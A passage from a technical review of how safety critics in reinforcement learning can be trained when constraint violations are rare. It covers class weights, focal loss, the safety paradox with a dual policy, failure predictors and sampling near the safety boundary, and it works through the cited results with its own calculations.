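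The squared-error loss most similar to focal loss multiplies the squared error by |δ|^κ, where δ is the error. With κ = 2, the loss is δ⁴. Minimizing it gives an estimate of 27% when the true risk is 5%, and 18% when the true risk is 1%, which is similar to the overestimation under focal loss. If the target never varies, the estimate is again exact.

Quantile regression uses absolute errors instead of squared errors, and it can fail badly on rare events. The 90% quantile of an outcome that happens 3% of the time is 0, so a critic that learned it would rate the windy flight near the wall as perfectly safe. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (2025) applies the quantile loss to the action values and adds a separate risk penalty computed from costs sampled from the replay buffer. If the sample contains no violations,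 it provides little information for estimating that risk.

Derajić, Bouzidi and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Neural Terminal Constraint for MPC-based Collision Avoidance in Dynamic Environments*, penalise a wrong verdict directly. Their network helps a mobile robot to estimate V, the smallest distance to an obstacle that the robot will have if it steers as well as it can. V is negative where a collision is unavoidable. With V̂ as the estimate, the loss is:

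μ·(V − V̂)² + (1 − μ)·exp(−V·V̂)

The second term grows when V and V̂ have opposite signs. The minimum keeps the sign of V but exaggerates its size. With μ = 0.5, a true margin of 0.1 metres becomes about 0.15 and a margin of −0.1 becomes about −0.15, so the boundary does not move. The term penalises false alarms as much as misses. Its extra push is proportional to the true margin, so it helps least with narrow misses.

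The network can only subtract from the measured distance to the obstacle, so one kind of miss, classifying a position inside an obstacle as safe, is impossible. The planner's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the best alternative, but that result reflects the whole planner, not just the network. The training targets also came from a solver that computes V exactly, so the network did not bootstrap.

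### Class weights fade in large networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training. After 1,000 passes through the data, most weighted networks divided the test images between cats and dogs in about the same proportions as the unweighted network. Models with different weights, each a majority vote over nine training runs, agreed on 82% of test labels on average. Individual runs that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%.

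The braking car shows why. Suppose the furthest recorded crash began 33 metres from the wall and the nearest safe stop at 41 metres, while the true boundary is 40. Any line between 33 and 41 separates the data perfectly. A logistic model can then keep lowering its loss forever by making the change from "unsafe" to "safe" steeper. If k is the steepness per metre, and only the nearest example on each side counts, the best place for the line is about:

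37 + log w / (2k)

With no weight, the line is at 37 metres, halfway across the gap. With w = 99, it moves to 38.1 metres when k = 2, but only to 37.2 metres when k = 10. In both cases, the critic still misses every car between the line and 40 metres. Replaying the crash 99 times has the same effect, which shrinks as k grows, because all the copies lie at 33 metres.

Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network weights, restored some of the effect of class weights. That fits the formula, since the penalty stops k from growing. Batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, also helped, but dropout, which randomly switches off units, did not. They saw it as a problem that the strength of a class weight depends on regularisation, an unrelated setting. When they removed some of the cats or dogs to create an imbalance, the network favoured the larger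 class, and weighting the loss did not correct this.

Later researchers mostly agree about the effect but disagree about how general it is. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) showed that weights change how fast a linear model converges on separable data. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated several of the experiments and reached the same conclusions. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that if training stops after finitely many steps, the weights still matter because they affect the margin, the distance between the model's dividing line and the nearest examples.

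In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) argued that a constant weight soon has a negligible effect because cross-entropy falls exponentially as an example moves further onto the correct side. They replaced this exponential tail with one that falls as a power of the margin. If the loss falls as one over the margin, a weight of w makes the line in the braking example divide the gap between the last crash and the first safe stop in the ratio √w to 1, however steep the model is. A weight of 49 puts the line at exactly 40 metres, 7 metres above the last crash and 1 metre below the first safe stop.

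Choosing that weight is harder in practice because the true boundary is unknown. For linear classifiers with far more inputs than examples, Wang and colleagues proved that the weight should be about the cube of the imbalance ratio. With 100 safe examples per unsafe one, that is a million. In their experiments with neural networks, the new loss beat reweighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. Those experiments used images and didn't test critics, and the proof may not apply to robots, which often have only a few dozen inputs.

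The effect of the class weights should fade less in a critic that trains alongside its policy. New data keep arriving, so the network rarely fits all of it, and Ju and colleagues also penalise steep outputs and large network weights. Fading is a greater risk in offline training, because the network can pass over the same fixed dataset many times. The problem remains when the critic bootstraps with squared error, since a network that matches every target has zero loss under any class weights.

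### Weights compared with a lower threshold

If a critic fits every pair exactly, a class weight does no more than oversampling. A weight of 9 with a threshold of 0.5 gives the same decisions as no weight with a threshold of 0.1. Lowering the threshold is better in that case because it needs no retraining, leaves the probabilities intact, and still works after a class weight's effect has faded. A conformal rule can also set the threshold from held-out unsafe examples. In the braking example with k = 2, the unweighted model gives a car at 40 metres a risk of about 0.25%, so a threshold of 0.25% would put the boundary in the right place.

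Weights can do more when the network is too small to fit every pair. In the earlier calculation, missing every unsafe pair added about as much to such a network's loss as slightly overstating the risk of every safe pair. A weight of 10 on unsafe pairs would multiply the loss from those misses by ten, so training would strongly favor using the network's limited capacity to separate unsafe pairs from safe ones. That can improve how the network ranks pairs by risk, which changing the threshold cannot do. Focal loss could have the same benefit, which would show up as fewer misses at the same false-alarm rate.

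### Evidence from a rare-event predictor

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare the misses of the same safety Q-function trained with and without class weights or focal loss. The nearest evidence comes from a crash predictor and computer vision.

Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, predicted crashes of a simulated moon lander and falls of a simulated two-legged walker. Both were already well trained, so safe samples outnumbered unsafe ones by about 12,600 to 1 for the lander and 15,600 to 1 for the walker. The predictor works in three stages:

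1. A network learns to score unsafe samples above safe ones, and a threshold on the score removes the obviously safe samples.
2. A classifier with two branches trains on the rest. One branch uses focal loss on batches with equal numbers from each class, and the other uses cross-entropy on ordinary batches.
3. The last layers of the classifier train further, with squared error on bootstrapped targets, using only episodes that ended in a crash or fall.

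| | After stage | False-negative rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lander** | 1 | 0.73% | 4.98% |
| | 2 | 0.87% | 1.59% |
| | 3 | 0.82% | 0.94% |
| **Walker** | 1 | 12.4% | 20.7% |
| | 2 | 9.9% | 11.3% |
| | 3 | 6.9% | 8.3% |

For the lander, the stage with focal loss did not reduce the misses, but it cut the false alarms to a third. For the walker, both the misses and the false alarms fell. A strict filter could not produce that result, because later stages never receive the samples that the first stage removed. The walker's later figures therefore probably use a different first threshold.

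Even the final false-alarm rates are high for events this rare. With 10,000 safe samples for each unsafe one, a rate of 0.94% means about 95 false alarms for every crash caught, and the walker's 8.3% means about 900.

The second stage introduces focal loss together with balanced batches, the second branch and a rescaled final layer. Bai and colleagues compared their method with older ones for imbalanced data, including class-balanced sampling, but did not test it with only focal loss removed. The third stage also selects episodes by how they ended, which inflates the estimated risk of states that usually turn out well.

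### Evidence from pedestrian detection

Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, adjusted the exponent of the focal loss for each pedestrian. They replaced κ = 2 with 2 − g, where g runs from 0 for a pedestrian who poses no immediate concern to 1 for one at the greatest risk. Two thirds of g depends on how soon a collision could happen and one third on distance. The loss therefore discounts a pedestrian less as the risk rises.

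One study further trained two detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS, on driving images from nuScenes. The validation images contained 159 pedestrians within 20 metres and 1.7 seconds of a possible collision, and the study counted how many of them each detector missed.

| Share of critical pedestrians missed | κ = 2 for everyone | κ = 1 for everyone | κ = 2 − g |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RetinaNet** | 11.9% | 10.1% | 9.4% |
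| **FCOS** | 8.2% | 17.0% | 5.0% |

The paper reports these gains as increases in recall, the share detected, of 2.5 percentage points for RetinaNet and 3.2 for FCOS, or about four and five more pedestrians. Even if each detector gained those pedestrians and lost none, changes all in one direction would occur by chance about 13% of the time with four pedestrians and 6% with five. For RetinaNet, setting κ = 1 for everyone would have found about three of the four additional pedestrians. Overall precision hardly changed, falling from 78.2% to 77.8% for RetinaNet and rising from 31.6% to 32.2% for FCOS.

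The change in the exponent multiplies a pedestrian's loss by 1/(1 − p)^g. At g = 1, this factor is 10 for a pedestrian to whom the detector assigns a probability of 90%, but only 1.1 for one at 10%. Most of the extra emphasis therefore goes to critical pedestrians that it already detects fairly well. A constant weight for critical pedestrians would do more for the worst misses, but Lyssenko and colleagues did not test one.

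They did test the two parts of g separately. Distance alone gave the same share of misses in the critical zone as the full score, for both detectors. A simple measure of urgency may therefore be enough, and for a critic trained on hindsight labels it could be the number of steps before the violation. But the result may not carry over to critics, because a detector's labels don't depend on what the car does next, and no policy learns to seek out the pedestrians the detector misses.

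## Does the shortage grow as the policy becomes safer?

Oversampling and reweighting use failures that the buffer already holds. An agent that is still learning also adds new ones, but it adds fewer as it gets safer. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, argue that a cost critic therefore gets worse as its policy improves. They call this the safety paradox, and it works as a loop:

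1. The critic helps the policy to avoid violations.
2. The new data contain fewer violations.
3. The critic's estimates become less accurate.
4. The policy relies on those estimates, so it becomes less safe.

An agent that learns to avoid violations collects fewer examples of them, so the shortage grows as the policy becomes safer. Rare rewards don't cause this problem, because an agent that learns to reach a rare reward collects it more often.

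Other researchers have described parts of the loop. The fear model of Lipton and colleagues and the unsafe buffer of Ju and colleagues guard against forgetting old failures. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) already used the word "paradox" for the problem of learning a safe policy without enough data on the dangerous region. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) similarly argues that near misses and crashes carry most of the useful information about driving but are so rare that training updates computed from ordinary driving are very noisy. Yang and colleagues add two theorems and an experiment.

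### The two theorems

Their critic estimates the same quantity as the safety Q-function, but for a state, averaged over the policy's actions. If N is the number of steps until the first violation, its true value is:

F(s) = E[γᴺ]

Suppose researchers estimate F(s) by starting K runs from s, waiting for the violation in each run, and averaging the K values of γᴺ. Theorem 1 bounds the average error of this estimate, as a fraction of the true value:

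average relative error ≤ |ln γ|·σ / √K + (ln γ)²·σ² / γ^μ

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of N. The bound grows if violations take longer to occur or their timing varies more.

In Theorem 2, one policy is safer than another in a given state if its next step is less likely to bring the agent closer to a violation. If several conditions hold, the safer policy has the larger variance in states far from a violation. Together, the theorems imply that a safer policy has a larger error bound.

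The theorems are about complete runs, but Yang and colleagues train a bootstrapped critic. They argue informally that the result also holds for the critic, because the larger variance also enters its targets.

### A random walk towards a cliff

Yang and colleagues illustrate the result with a random walk. An agent starts L steps from a cliff edge. On each move it steps towards the edge with probability p, where p is above 0.5, and away from it otherwise. A lower p means a safer policy.

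To reach the edge, the agent must make L net steps forward. Each net step takes a random number of moves, with mean 1/(2p − 1) and variance 4p(1 − p)/(2p − 1)³. The L numbers are independent, so their means and variances add up:

μ = L / (2p − 1) and σ² = L·4p(1 − p) / (2p − 1)³

The variance formula in the paper's appendix should have L, not L², because the number of moves varies independently from one net step to the next. L² would be correct if every net step took the same random number of moves. For L = 10, the printed formula makes the variance ten times too large.

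The walk is simple enough to calculate the true value exactly, and with it the typical error of an estimate from K runs. The value is φᴸ, where:

φ = [ 1 − √(1 − 4p(1 − p)γ²) ] / [ 2(1 − p)γ ]

The table uses L = 10, γ = 0.97 and K = 100.

| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.6 (safer) |
|---|---|---|
| **Mean steps to violation** | 12.5 | 50 |
| **Variance of steps to violation** | 7.0 | 1,200 |
| **True value F** | 0.69 | 0.30 |
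| **Typical relative error of the estimate** | 0.8% | 6.1% |
| **Bound from Theorem 1** | 1.8% | 521% |

The qualitative conclusion still holds after the correction. The share of steps that end in a violation falls from 8% to 2%, and the typical error becomes eight times larger.

The bound grows much faster than the error. A critic that outputs 0 everywhere has a relative error of 100%, so a bound of 521% gives no useful information. Almost all of the bound comes from the term without K, which stays the same however many runs the researchers collect. That term is a by-product of the proof, which compares both the estimate and the true value with γ^μ. For p = 0.6, γ^μ is 0.22 and the true value is 0.30. The estimate itself converges because it is an average of independent runs. With 10,000 runs, its typical error would fall to 0.6%, but the bound would still be above 500%.

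The theorem also understates one part of the problem because it keeps the number of runs, K, fixed. Every run ends in a violation, so both policies supply 100 violations, but the safer policy needs 5,000 steps to do this and the other needs 1,250. With 5,000 steps, the less safe policy would complete 400 runs, and its typical error would be 0.4%, a sixteenth of the safer policy's.

### Which states and errors the theorems cover

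Theorem 1 assumes that the number of steps to a violation, N, has a finite mean, so a violation must eventually occur with certainty from every state where one is possible. A drone that has a 3% chance of hitting a wall during its flight and otherwise lands safely doesn't meet this assumption, because N is infinite in 97% of flights.

Theorem 2 is more restrictive. In every state it covers, both policies must have at least a 50% chance of moving closer to a violation on the next step. It therefore compares policies that both drift towards failure, one more slowly than the other. The theorem doesn't cover policies that reliably steer away from danger, which are the kind safe reinforcement learning is supposed to produce.

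The proof of Theorem 2 also has a gap. It changes the policy in one state at a time and assumes that the time to violation from every other state stays the same, which is wrong if the agent can return to the changed state. In the random walk, an agent one step behind the start must pass the start again to reach the edge, so changing its behaviour at the start also changes its time to violation from one step behind. The theorem's conclusion still holds in the walk, but the proof doesn't establish it in general.

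The drone shows what happens outside the theorems. Ignore discounting, and suppose that researchers estimate its risk from 100 flights.

| | Risk of 3% | Risk of 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical error in percentage points** | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| **Typical error relative to the true risk** | 57% | 182% |
| **Chance that no flight hits the wall** | 5% | 74% |

As the drone becomes safer, the relative error grows but the absolute error shrinks. Thresholds apply to absolute values, so an error of half a percentage point rarely matters at a threshold of 0.1. The same error matters more if a system has to distinguish between very small risks.

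Both theorems bound only the size of the critic's error, so neither predicts whether it will err towards "safe" or "unsafe". The average over runs is an unbiased estimate of the risk, but for the safer drone, 74% of such estimates would be exactly zero, and the others would be at least 1%, more than three times the true risk. Most critics trained on so little data would therefore underestimate the danger.

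The theorems also don't cover actions that a safe policy no longer takes. A filter has to evaluate every action the policy proposes, including unusual ones. If the agent stopped driving close to walls long ago, the critic gets no new data on doing so, and its estimates for those actions can drift as the network trains on other data.

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) reports an experiment in which an existing method, FISOR, was trained offline on a dataset without unsafe samples. In the task, a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running around a circle and must not cross a boundary on the left or right. FISOR's critic could not distinguish states that lead to a violation from states that don't, and the resulting policy pursued reward and often crossed the boundary. The evidence is a visualisation of a single task, with no error rate.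 The dataset was also fixed, so the experiment doesn't test whether a policy's own improvement causes the shortage.

### A second policy that looks for violations

Yang and colleagues conclude that the only way out of the loop is to collect more violations. They train a second policy to cause them, which they call the dual policy. The original, the primal policy, still tries to earn reward safely. Each policy has its own critic. Training works as follows:

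1. **Activation.** The system tracks how often the primal critic rates a step as safe, meaning that its value is at most 0.1. If the running average is above 95%, the dual policy collects half of the new samples. Otherwise the primal policy collects all of them. The total number of samples stays the same.
2. **Training the dual policy.** The dual policy learns to maximise its own critic's value, so it looks for actions that lead to violations soon.
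3. **Importance weights.** When the primal critic trains on a step that the dual policy collected, the system multiplies the loss by the relative probability that the primal policy would have taken the same actions up to that point.
4. **The KL limit.** A penalty keeps the two policies similar. It is based on KL divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are.

The activation rule depends on the critic's estimates. If the critic wrongly rates dangerous steps as safe, the measured share of safe steps rises and the dual policy becomes more likely to start collecting violations, which is the right response to missed dangers. A critic that is too pessimistic may keep the dual policy switched off, but extra violations are less useful for training such a critic.

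A violation's weight is the product of the weights at each step leading to it. If the dual policy reaches a hazard through ten actions that are each half as likely under the primal policy, the weight is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. A thousand such violations then count about as much as one that the primal policy commits. If the policies differ too much, the weights fall almost to zero and the new violations have almost no effect on the primal critic.

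The KL limit only partly prevents this. It requires the average logarithm of the probability ratio at each step to be at least −δ, and Yang and colleagues use δ = 5. At that limit, a typical weight would shrink by a factor of e⁵, or about 150, on every step. The policies were presumably much closer than the limit allows for most of training, but the paper doesn't report the size of the weights.

The weights may be unnecessary for training the primal critic. The dual policy changes which states and actions appear in the data, but not how the environment responds to them, and the target for each state-action pair uses the primal policy's choice of next action. A critic that can fit every pair exactly would therefore learn the correct risk without weights, as it did when replay selected situations regardless of how they ended. The weights matter when the network is too small to fit everything,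 because they make it fit the states that the primal policy visits more closely. But they also reduce the influence of the violations that the dual policy was trained to collect. Yang and colleagues did not test the method without weights.

### Results on 14 simulated tasks

The experiments used 14 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot environments. Eight involved moving past hazards or staying inside an area, and six involved running without breaking a speed limit. Yang and colleagues compared their method with seven established methods and with a version of the same algorithm that lacked the dual policy.

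Without the dual policy, violations made up less than 1% of the replay buffer in nearly all tasks by the end of training. Adding the dual policy made the share about ten times higher in most tasks.

The table shows the number of violating steps per episode and the return, averaged over the last 10% of training and five runs per task.

| Task | Cost without dual policy | Cost with dual policy | Return without | Return with |
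|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PointGoal** | 0.61 | 0.09 | 26.5 | 25.8 |
| **PointPush** | 0.78 | 0.44 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
| **Hopper** | 2.23 | 0.33 | 2,948 | 3,119 |
| **Humanoid** | 0.09 | 0.01 | 5,351 | 5,270 |
| **Walker2d** | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2,787 | 2,620 |
| **HalfCheetah** | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2,809 | 2,832 |

The clearest gain is on PointGoal, where a small robot drives past hazards to a target. The difference in cost is nearly five standard errors on PointGoal, about two on Humanoid, and less than 1.5 on PointPush and Hopper, because the five runs varied so much on those last two tasks. An older method, a Lagrangian version of the same algorithm, also reached a cost of 0.09 on PointGoal, but its return was only 14.7.

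Both versions had no measurable violations on HalfCheetah, so a low share of violations did not always lead to an unsafe policy. The buffer could hold all 2 million training steps, so it never discarded old data, and even a 0.5% share of violations would have given the critic 10,000 examples. Most of these probably came from early in training, when the policy behaved very differently. The dual policy may therefore help more by supplying violations close to the current policy's behavior than by raising their number. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

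Yang and colleagues also measured the critics' errors after training, on 100,000 states in each of four navigation tasks. The errors clustered tightly around zero with the dual policy and spread more widely in both directions without it. This is the most direct evidence that more violations improve the critic, but the paper shows only histograms and gives no false-negative rate. If the researchers tested each critic on states from its own policy, the safer policy's critic would also have had an easier test, since more of its states would have a true value near zero.

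The measurements come from the end of training, so they don't show the loop developing. A direct test would measure the critic's error on a fixed set of dangerous states at several points in training, to see whether the error rises as the policy becomes safer. Without the dual policy, costs kept spiking late in training, as the paradox predicts, but continued exploration could produce the same pattern.

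Yang and colleagues reject prioritised replay in their introduction because it can only repeat the failures already in the buffer. None of the methods they tested uses prioritised replay or any other oversampling, so their results don't show how much of the improvement these simpler methods would have achieved.

### When the second policy does harm

The dual policy can also increase violations if the system uses it too often or lets it deviate too far. Yang and colleagues varied both settings on eight tasks; the defaults are 95% and δ = 5. Costs in the table are relative to the cost of PPO, a standard algorithm, on the same task.

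| Setting | Average cost | Cost on CarPush | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Activate above 50% safe steps** | 0.020 | 0.150 | 0.923 |
| **Above 90%** | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.949 |
| **Above 95% (default)** | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.938 |
| **Above 98%** | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.934 |
| **KL limit δ = 2** | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.890 |
| **δ = 5 (default)** | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.938 |
| **δ = 10** | 0.060 | 0.387 | 0.833 |

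Almost all of the increase at 50% came from CarPush, in which a simulated car pushes an object to a target. On the other seven tasks, the average cost at 50% was about the same as at the default. With δ = 10, the policy also lost nearly all its return on CarPush, and its cost on PointPush rose from 0.002 to 0.061. Yang and colleagues suggest that the data from the two policies became too different. Shrinking importance weights would fit that explanation, but they did not test it.

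Between 98% and 90%, using the dual policy more often reduced the cost and slightly raised the return. Some extra violations therefore helped on average, and the default was not the best value tested.

These extra violations are acceptable only in a simulator. Raising the share of violations from 0.5% to 5% over 2 million steps adds 90,000 violating steps. Yang and colleagues say their method is for systems that train in simulation before moving to the real world. For robots that learn in the real world, they suggest combining it with methods in which the violations happen inside a model of the environment.

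### Failures from weaker agents

Failures can also come from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used this idea in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* to test finished agents. One agent controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After 300,000 training episodes, a typical version fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Another 300,000 episodes of random testing would still have a 6.5% chance of finding no falls.

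Learning to predict such falls from the finished agent would take far more episodes than training the agent did. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a failure predictor on records from the whole of training, when falls were more common. The predictor estimated the probability of failure from the starting position, how far training had progressed and, where relevant, the amount of random exploration. To find a failure, the system drew many starting positions, ran the agent from the one with the highest estimated risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

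| Median episodes needed to find one failure | Random testing | Replaying past failures | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humanoid** | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |
| **Simulated driving** | 1,000 | none found | 5 |

In the median case, the predictor needed about 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing for the humanoid and 198 times fewer for driving. Including the time to train the predictor, the search was 61 times faster for the humanoid and 27 times faster for driving.

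The column for replaying past failures is relevant to oversampling. These tests reran the agent from starting positions where it had failed during training, most recent first. This was often better than random testing at finding failures, but one humanoid agent had learned to handle all of those positions and still fell from others. The driving agents also passed every replayed case. A critic trained by replaying only old failures could likewise miss the failures that the current policy still has.

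The predictor can also help estimate how often the agent fails. Testing only the riskiest starts would overstate the failure rate, so the method samples each start in proportion to its natural probability times the square root of its estimated risk, then corrects with importance weights. Suppose 1% of starts have a failure risk of 1 in 1,000 and the rest have a risk of 1 in 10 million. The square roots differ by a factor of 100, so the risky starts make up about half of the tests instead of 1%. Failures become about 50 times more common, but each failure from a risky start has a weight of about 0.02, which keeps the estimate correct on average. For the humanoid, this method needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000.

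The approach assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which the risk is g(x)·h(θ), where x is the starting position and θ describes the agent. Weak agents provide many failures to learn g from, which is how difficult each position is. The estimate of h, which reflects the final agent's strength, can be badly wrong without affecting the search, because the search uses only the ranking of positions. If the final agent fails in a completely new way, data from weaker agents won't reveal it.

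A cost critic with a fixed threshold needs accurate risk estimates as well as a correct ranking. The predictor usually overestimates the final agent's risk because its training data came from weaker agents. Overestimation is useful when searching for failures but would cause false alarms in a filter. Uesato and colleagues used the predictor only to test agents, not to train a critic, though they note that developers could add the failures it finds to later training.

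*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) deliberately creates a weaker agent from a language model. The method changes the model's weights so that it produces a chosen rare output more often, then uses importance weights to estimate how often the original model would produce it. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as sampling the original model.

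The method faces the same conflict as the dual policy, because a bigger change produces more rare events but less stable weights. It monitors the effective sample size, which measures how many samples contribute after weighting, and strengthens the penalty when a few samples start to dominate. This is more flexible than a fixed KL limit. A similar rule could detect when a dual policy's violations no longer contribute after weighting, but this is untested in cost critics.

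### Recorded failures

Developers can also record failures before the agent starts learning online, as Thananjeyan and colleagues did for Recovery RL. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applies this to robot arms that improve an already working policy through further practice. In this work, a failure is any event that would require a person to step in. The simulated tasks include pushing an object around a fragile vase and kicking a ball without sending it out of bounds.

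For each simulated task, they added noise to the pre-trained policy's actions and kept the runs that failed, which gave 20,000 to 200,000 transitions. The noise imitates later exploration, so the recorded failures should resemble those the robot will face. On a physical arm, a person steered the robot into likely failures by remote control, and recording these took 10 to 20 minutes per task.

The recordings train a world model that predicts the next few states and whether any of them violates a constraint. During online practice, the model checks each proposed action, and a recovery policy takes over when the predicted risk is too high, as in Recovery RL. Both the world model and the recovery policy stay fixed during this phase. Li and colleagues say they fix the recovery policy because online practice produces too few failures to train it further.

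In simulation, the safety system reduced failing episodes by 43.6% on average compared with the same learning algorithm without it. On the physical arm, it reduced failures by 73.1% on average across three tasks, with 50 training episodes per task. The system adds the recorded failures, the critic and the recovery policy together, so these comparisons don't show how much the failure data contributed.

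A second comparison replaced the world model with a bootstrapped critic like the one in Recovery RL.

| Failing episodes in 1 million steps | World model | Recovery RL critic |
|---|---|---|
| **Pushing within a boundary** | 951 | 1,251 |
| **Kicking a ball within a boundary** | 879 | 1,687 |
| **Pushing a fragile object past a wall** | 3,393 | 4,234 |
| **Pushing around a vase** | 1,915 | 2,175 |

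The world model led to fewer failures on all four tasks, though on the vase task the difference was much smaller than the variation between runs. The world model may have helped because it predicts a few steps directly, so the cost signal doesn't have to travel back through many bootstrapped updates. The paper reports no false-negative rate for either critic.

A fixed critic keeps its failure data as the policy improves, so it avoids the loop that Yang and colleagues describe. But that data never includes new kinds of failure that the improved policy runs into. Hundreds or thousands of failing episodes remained on every simulated task. In some, the world model may have missed the danger, and in others it may have detected the danger too late for the recovery policy to prevent the failure.

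## Does sampling near the estimated boundary help?

Collecting more violations gives a critic more unsafe examples, but many of them may be far from the boundary, like the cars still at full speed 5 metres from the wall. Searching for a single braking distance shows how much more informative samples near the boundary are.

Suppose researchers want to find the shortest distance from a wall at which a car travelling at 20 metres per second can brake and still stop in time. They know that it crashes if it brakes at the wall and stops if it brakes 100 metres away. Bisection always tests the midpoint between the longest distance known to end in a crash and the shortest known to be safe. The car stops from 50 metres, crashes from 25 and from 37.5, stops from 43.75, and so on. Each test halves the gap between those two distances, so ten tests shrink it by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to the range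 from 39.94 to 40.04 metres.

Random tests narrow the gap much more slowly. After n tests at random distances, the nearest one on each side of the boundary is on average about 1/n of the range away, so the gap is about 2/n of the range. Narrowing it to the same 10 centimetres takes about 2,000 tests. Only tests inside the gap help locate the boundary. Once the car has stopped from 50 metres, for example, another stop from 90 adds no information. When the gap is 10 metres wide, only one random test in ten falls inside it.

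Noise and extra dimensions both reduce the advantage. If one result in ten is misleading, perhaps because of a gust of wind, all ten results are right only 35% of the time, and a single early error confines every later test to the wrong part of the range. In a system with eight variables, the boundary is a seven-dimensional surface, so bisection along one variable has to be repeated for every combination of the other seven. With each range divided into ten steps, that means about four tests for each of 10 million combinations, or 40 million tests, which is only 60% fewer than testing all 100 million points. A critic that generalises between similar states needs far fewer tests than this, whatever the sampling rule.

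### Dangers away from the boundary

Suppose a driver who starts to brake between 70 and 72 metres from the wall hits a patch of ice and skids off the road. Bisection never finds the ice, because its first test, at 50 metres, ends in a stop, and every later test is closer to the wall. A critic trained on the ten results would rate braking at 71 metres as safe. Random tests locate the 40-metre boundary inefficiently, but 228 of them have a 99% chance of hitting the ice at least once.

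Sampling near the estimated boundary therefore helps most when the critic predicts a danger but puts its boundary in the wrong place. The smoothing critic described earlier put the boundary at 36.5 metres. A new test there ends in a crash and pushes the estimate outwards, towards 40. But if the critic rates a whole dangerous region as safe, that region has no estimated boundary to sample near.

A simple safeguard is to choose some of the tests at random. If one test in ten is random, finding the ice with 99% probability takes about 2,300 tests in total, and a smaller patch would take more.

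### Rules for choosing the next sample

The rule that needs the least computation picks the state-action pairs whose critic value is closest to the threshold. Srinivasan and colleagues used a version of it, choosing actions with estimated risk just below the threshold. But for a critic with a discount factor, a value near the threshold does not mean its estimate is uncertain. With a discount of 0.97 and a threshold of 0.1, a guaranteed crash 76 steps away and a 10% risk of an immediate crash both have values near the threshold, and the critic's estimates of both may be exactly right.

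A second rule samples states where an ensemble, a group of critics that start from different random weights, disagrees. The critics should differ more where they have less data. This rule could find the ice patch if some of the critics output a high risk there. But if critics trained on rare violations default to a low value on unfamiliar inputs, as the results of Kang and colleagues suggest, they may all output a low risk for the ice.

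Under the strictest selection rule, the learner tests a sample only if the hypotheses that still fit the data disagree about it. The learner starts with a class of hypotheses, such as "the car crashes below some distance and stops above it", and each result eliminates some of them. For this class, the learner samples from the same gap as in bisection, between the longest distance at which the car crashed and the shortest at which it stopped.

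The rule can miss any danger that the class leaves out. No candidate above includes the ice patch, so the learner never tests for it. If the class also allowed one 2-metre danger zone anywhere, the learner would need about 30 more tests, spaced 2 metres apart, to check the 60 metres beyond the boundary. A large neural network can represent almost any pattern, so networks that fit the data can disagree nearly everywhere that lacks a sample. The rule then has little basis for choosing one test over another.

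### Calculating the boundary from the physics

If the equations of motion are known, researchers can calculate the boundary. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) did this for a car driven at racing speed in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*. Their network estimates the smallest margin the car will have to the road edge over the next few seconds under the best possible control. States with a margin of zero or more form the safe set.

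The training loss measures how well the network satisfies, at sampled states, an equation that links the margin to the car's motion, so training needs no recorded accidents. The choice of states still matters because errors near the boundary affect which states the filter treats as safe.

A car that only just stays on the road is moving parallel to the edge when it touches it, because it would cross if it were still moving outwards. Similarly, when the braking car only just avoids a crash, it has its brakes fully on and reaches the wall at zero speed. At t seconds before that moment, its speed was 5t metres per second and its distance from the wall was 2.5t² metres. Four seconds before, it was travelling at 20 metres per second, 40 metres from the wall, which is exactly on the boundary. Other values of t give the boundary at other speeds, without a test or a crash.

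Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from control theory, extends this reasoning to more complicated systems. Dallas and colleagues generate the samples in three steps:

1. They draw random states from inside the road.
2. From each one, they use gradient descent to find a state at the road edge where the car moves parallel to the edge while its controls push it back towards the road as hard as they can.
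3. They run the equations of motion backwards from there, using the control that the principle prescribes at every moment.

They then shift the samples sideways by up to 10 centimetres, so that some fall on each side of the boundary. The track is an oval with 20-metre straights and turns with a 12-metre radius, and the car must stay within 3 metres of the centre line. The car's state has eight variables, including speed, steering angle and sideslip.

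For every network, 40% of the training samples came from the interior of the safe region. The other 60% came either from this procedure or from what the paper calls uniform boundary sampling, which apparently means sampling states evenly along the road edges. If so, the paper compares sampling at the boundary where a violation happens with sampling near the boundary where it becomes unavoidable. For the braking car, these boundaries would be the wall and the 40-metre line.

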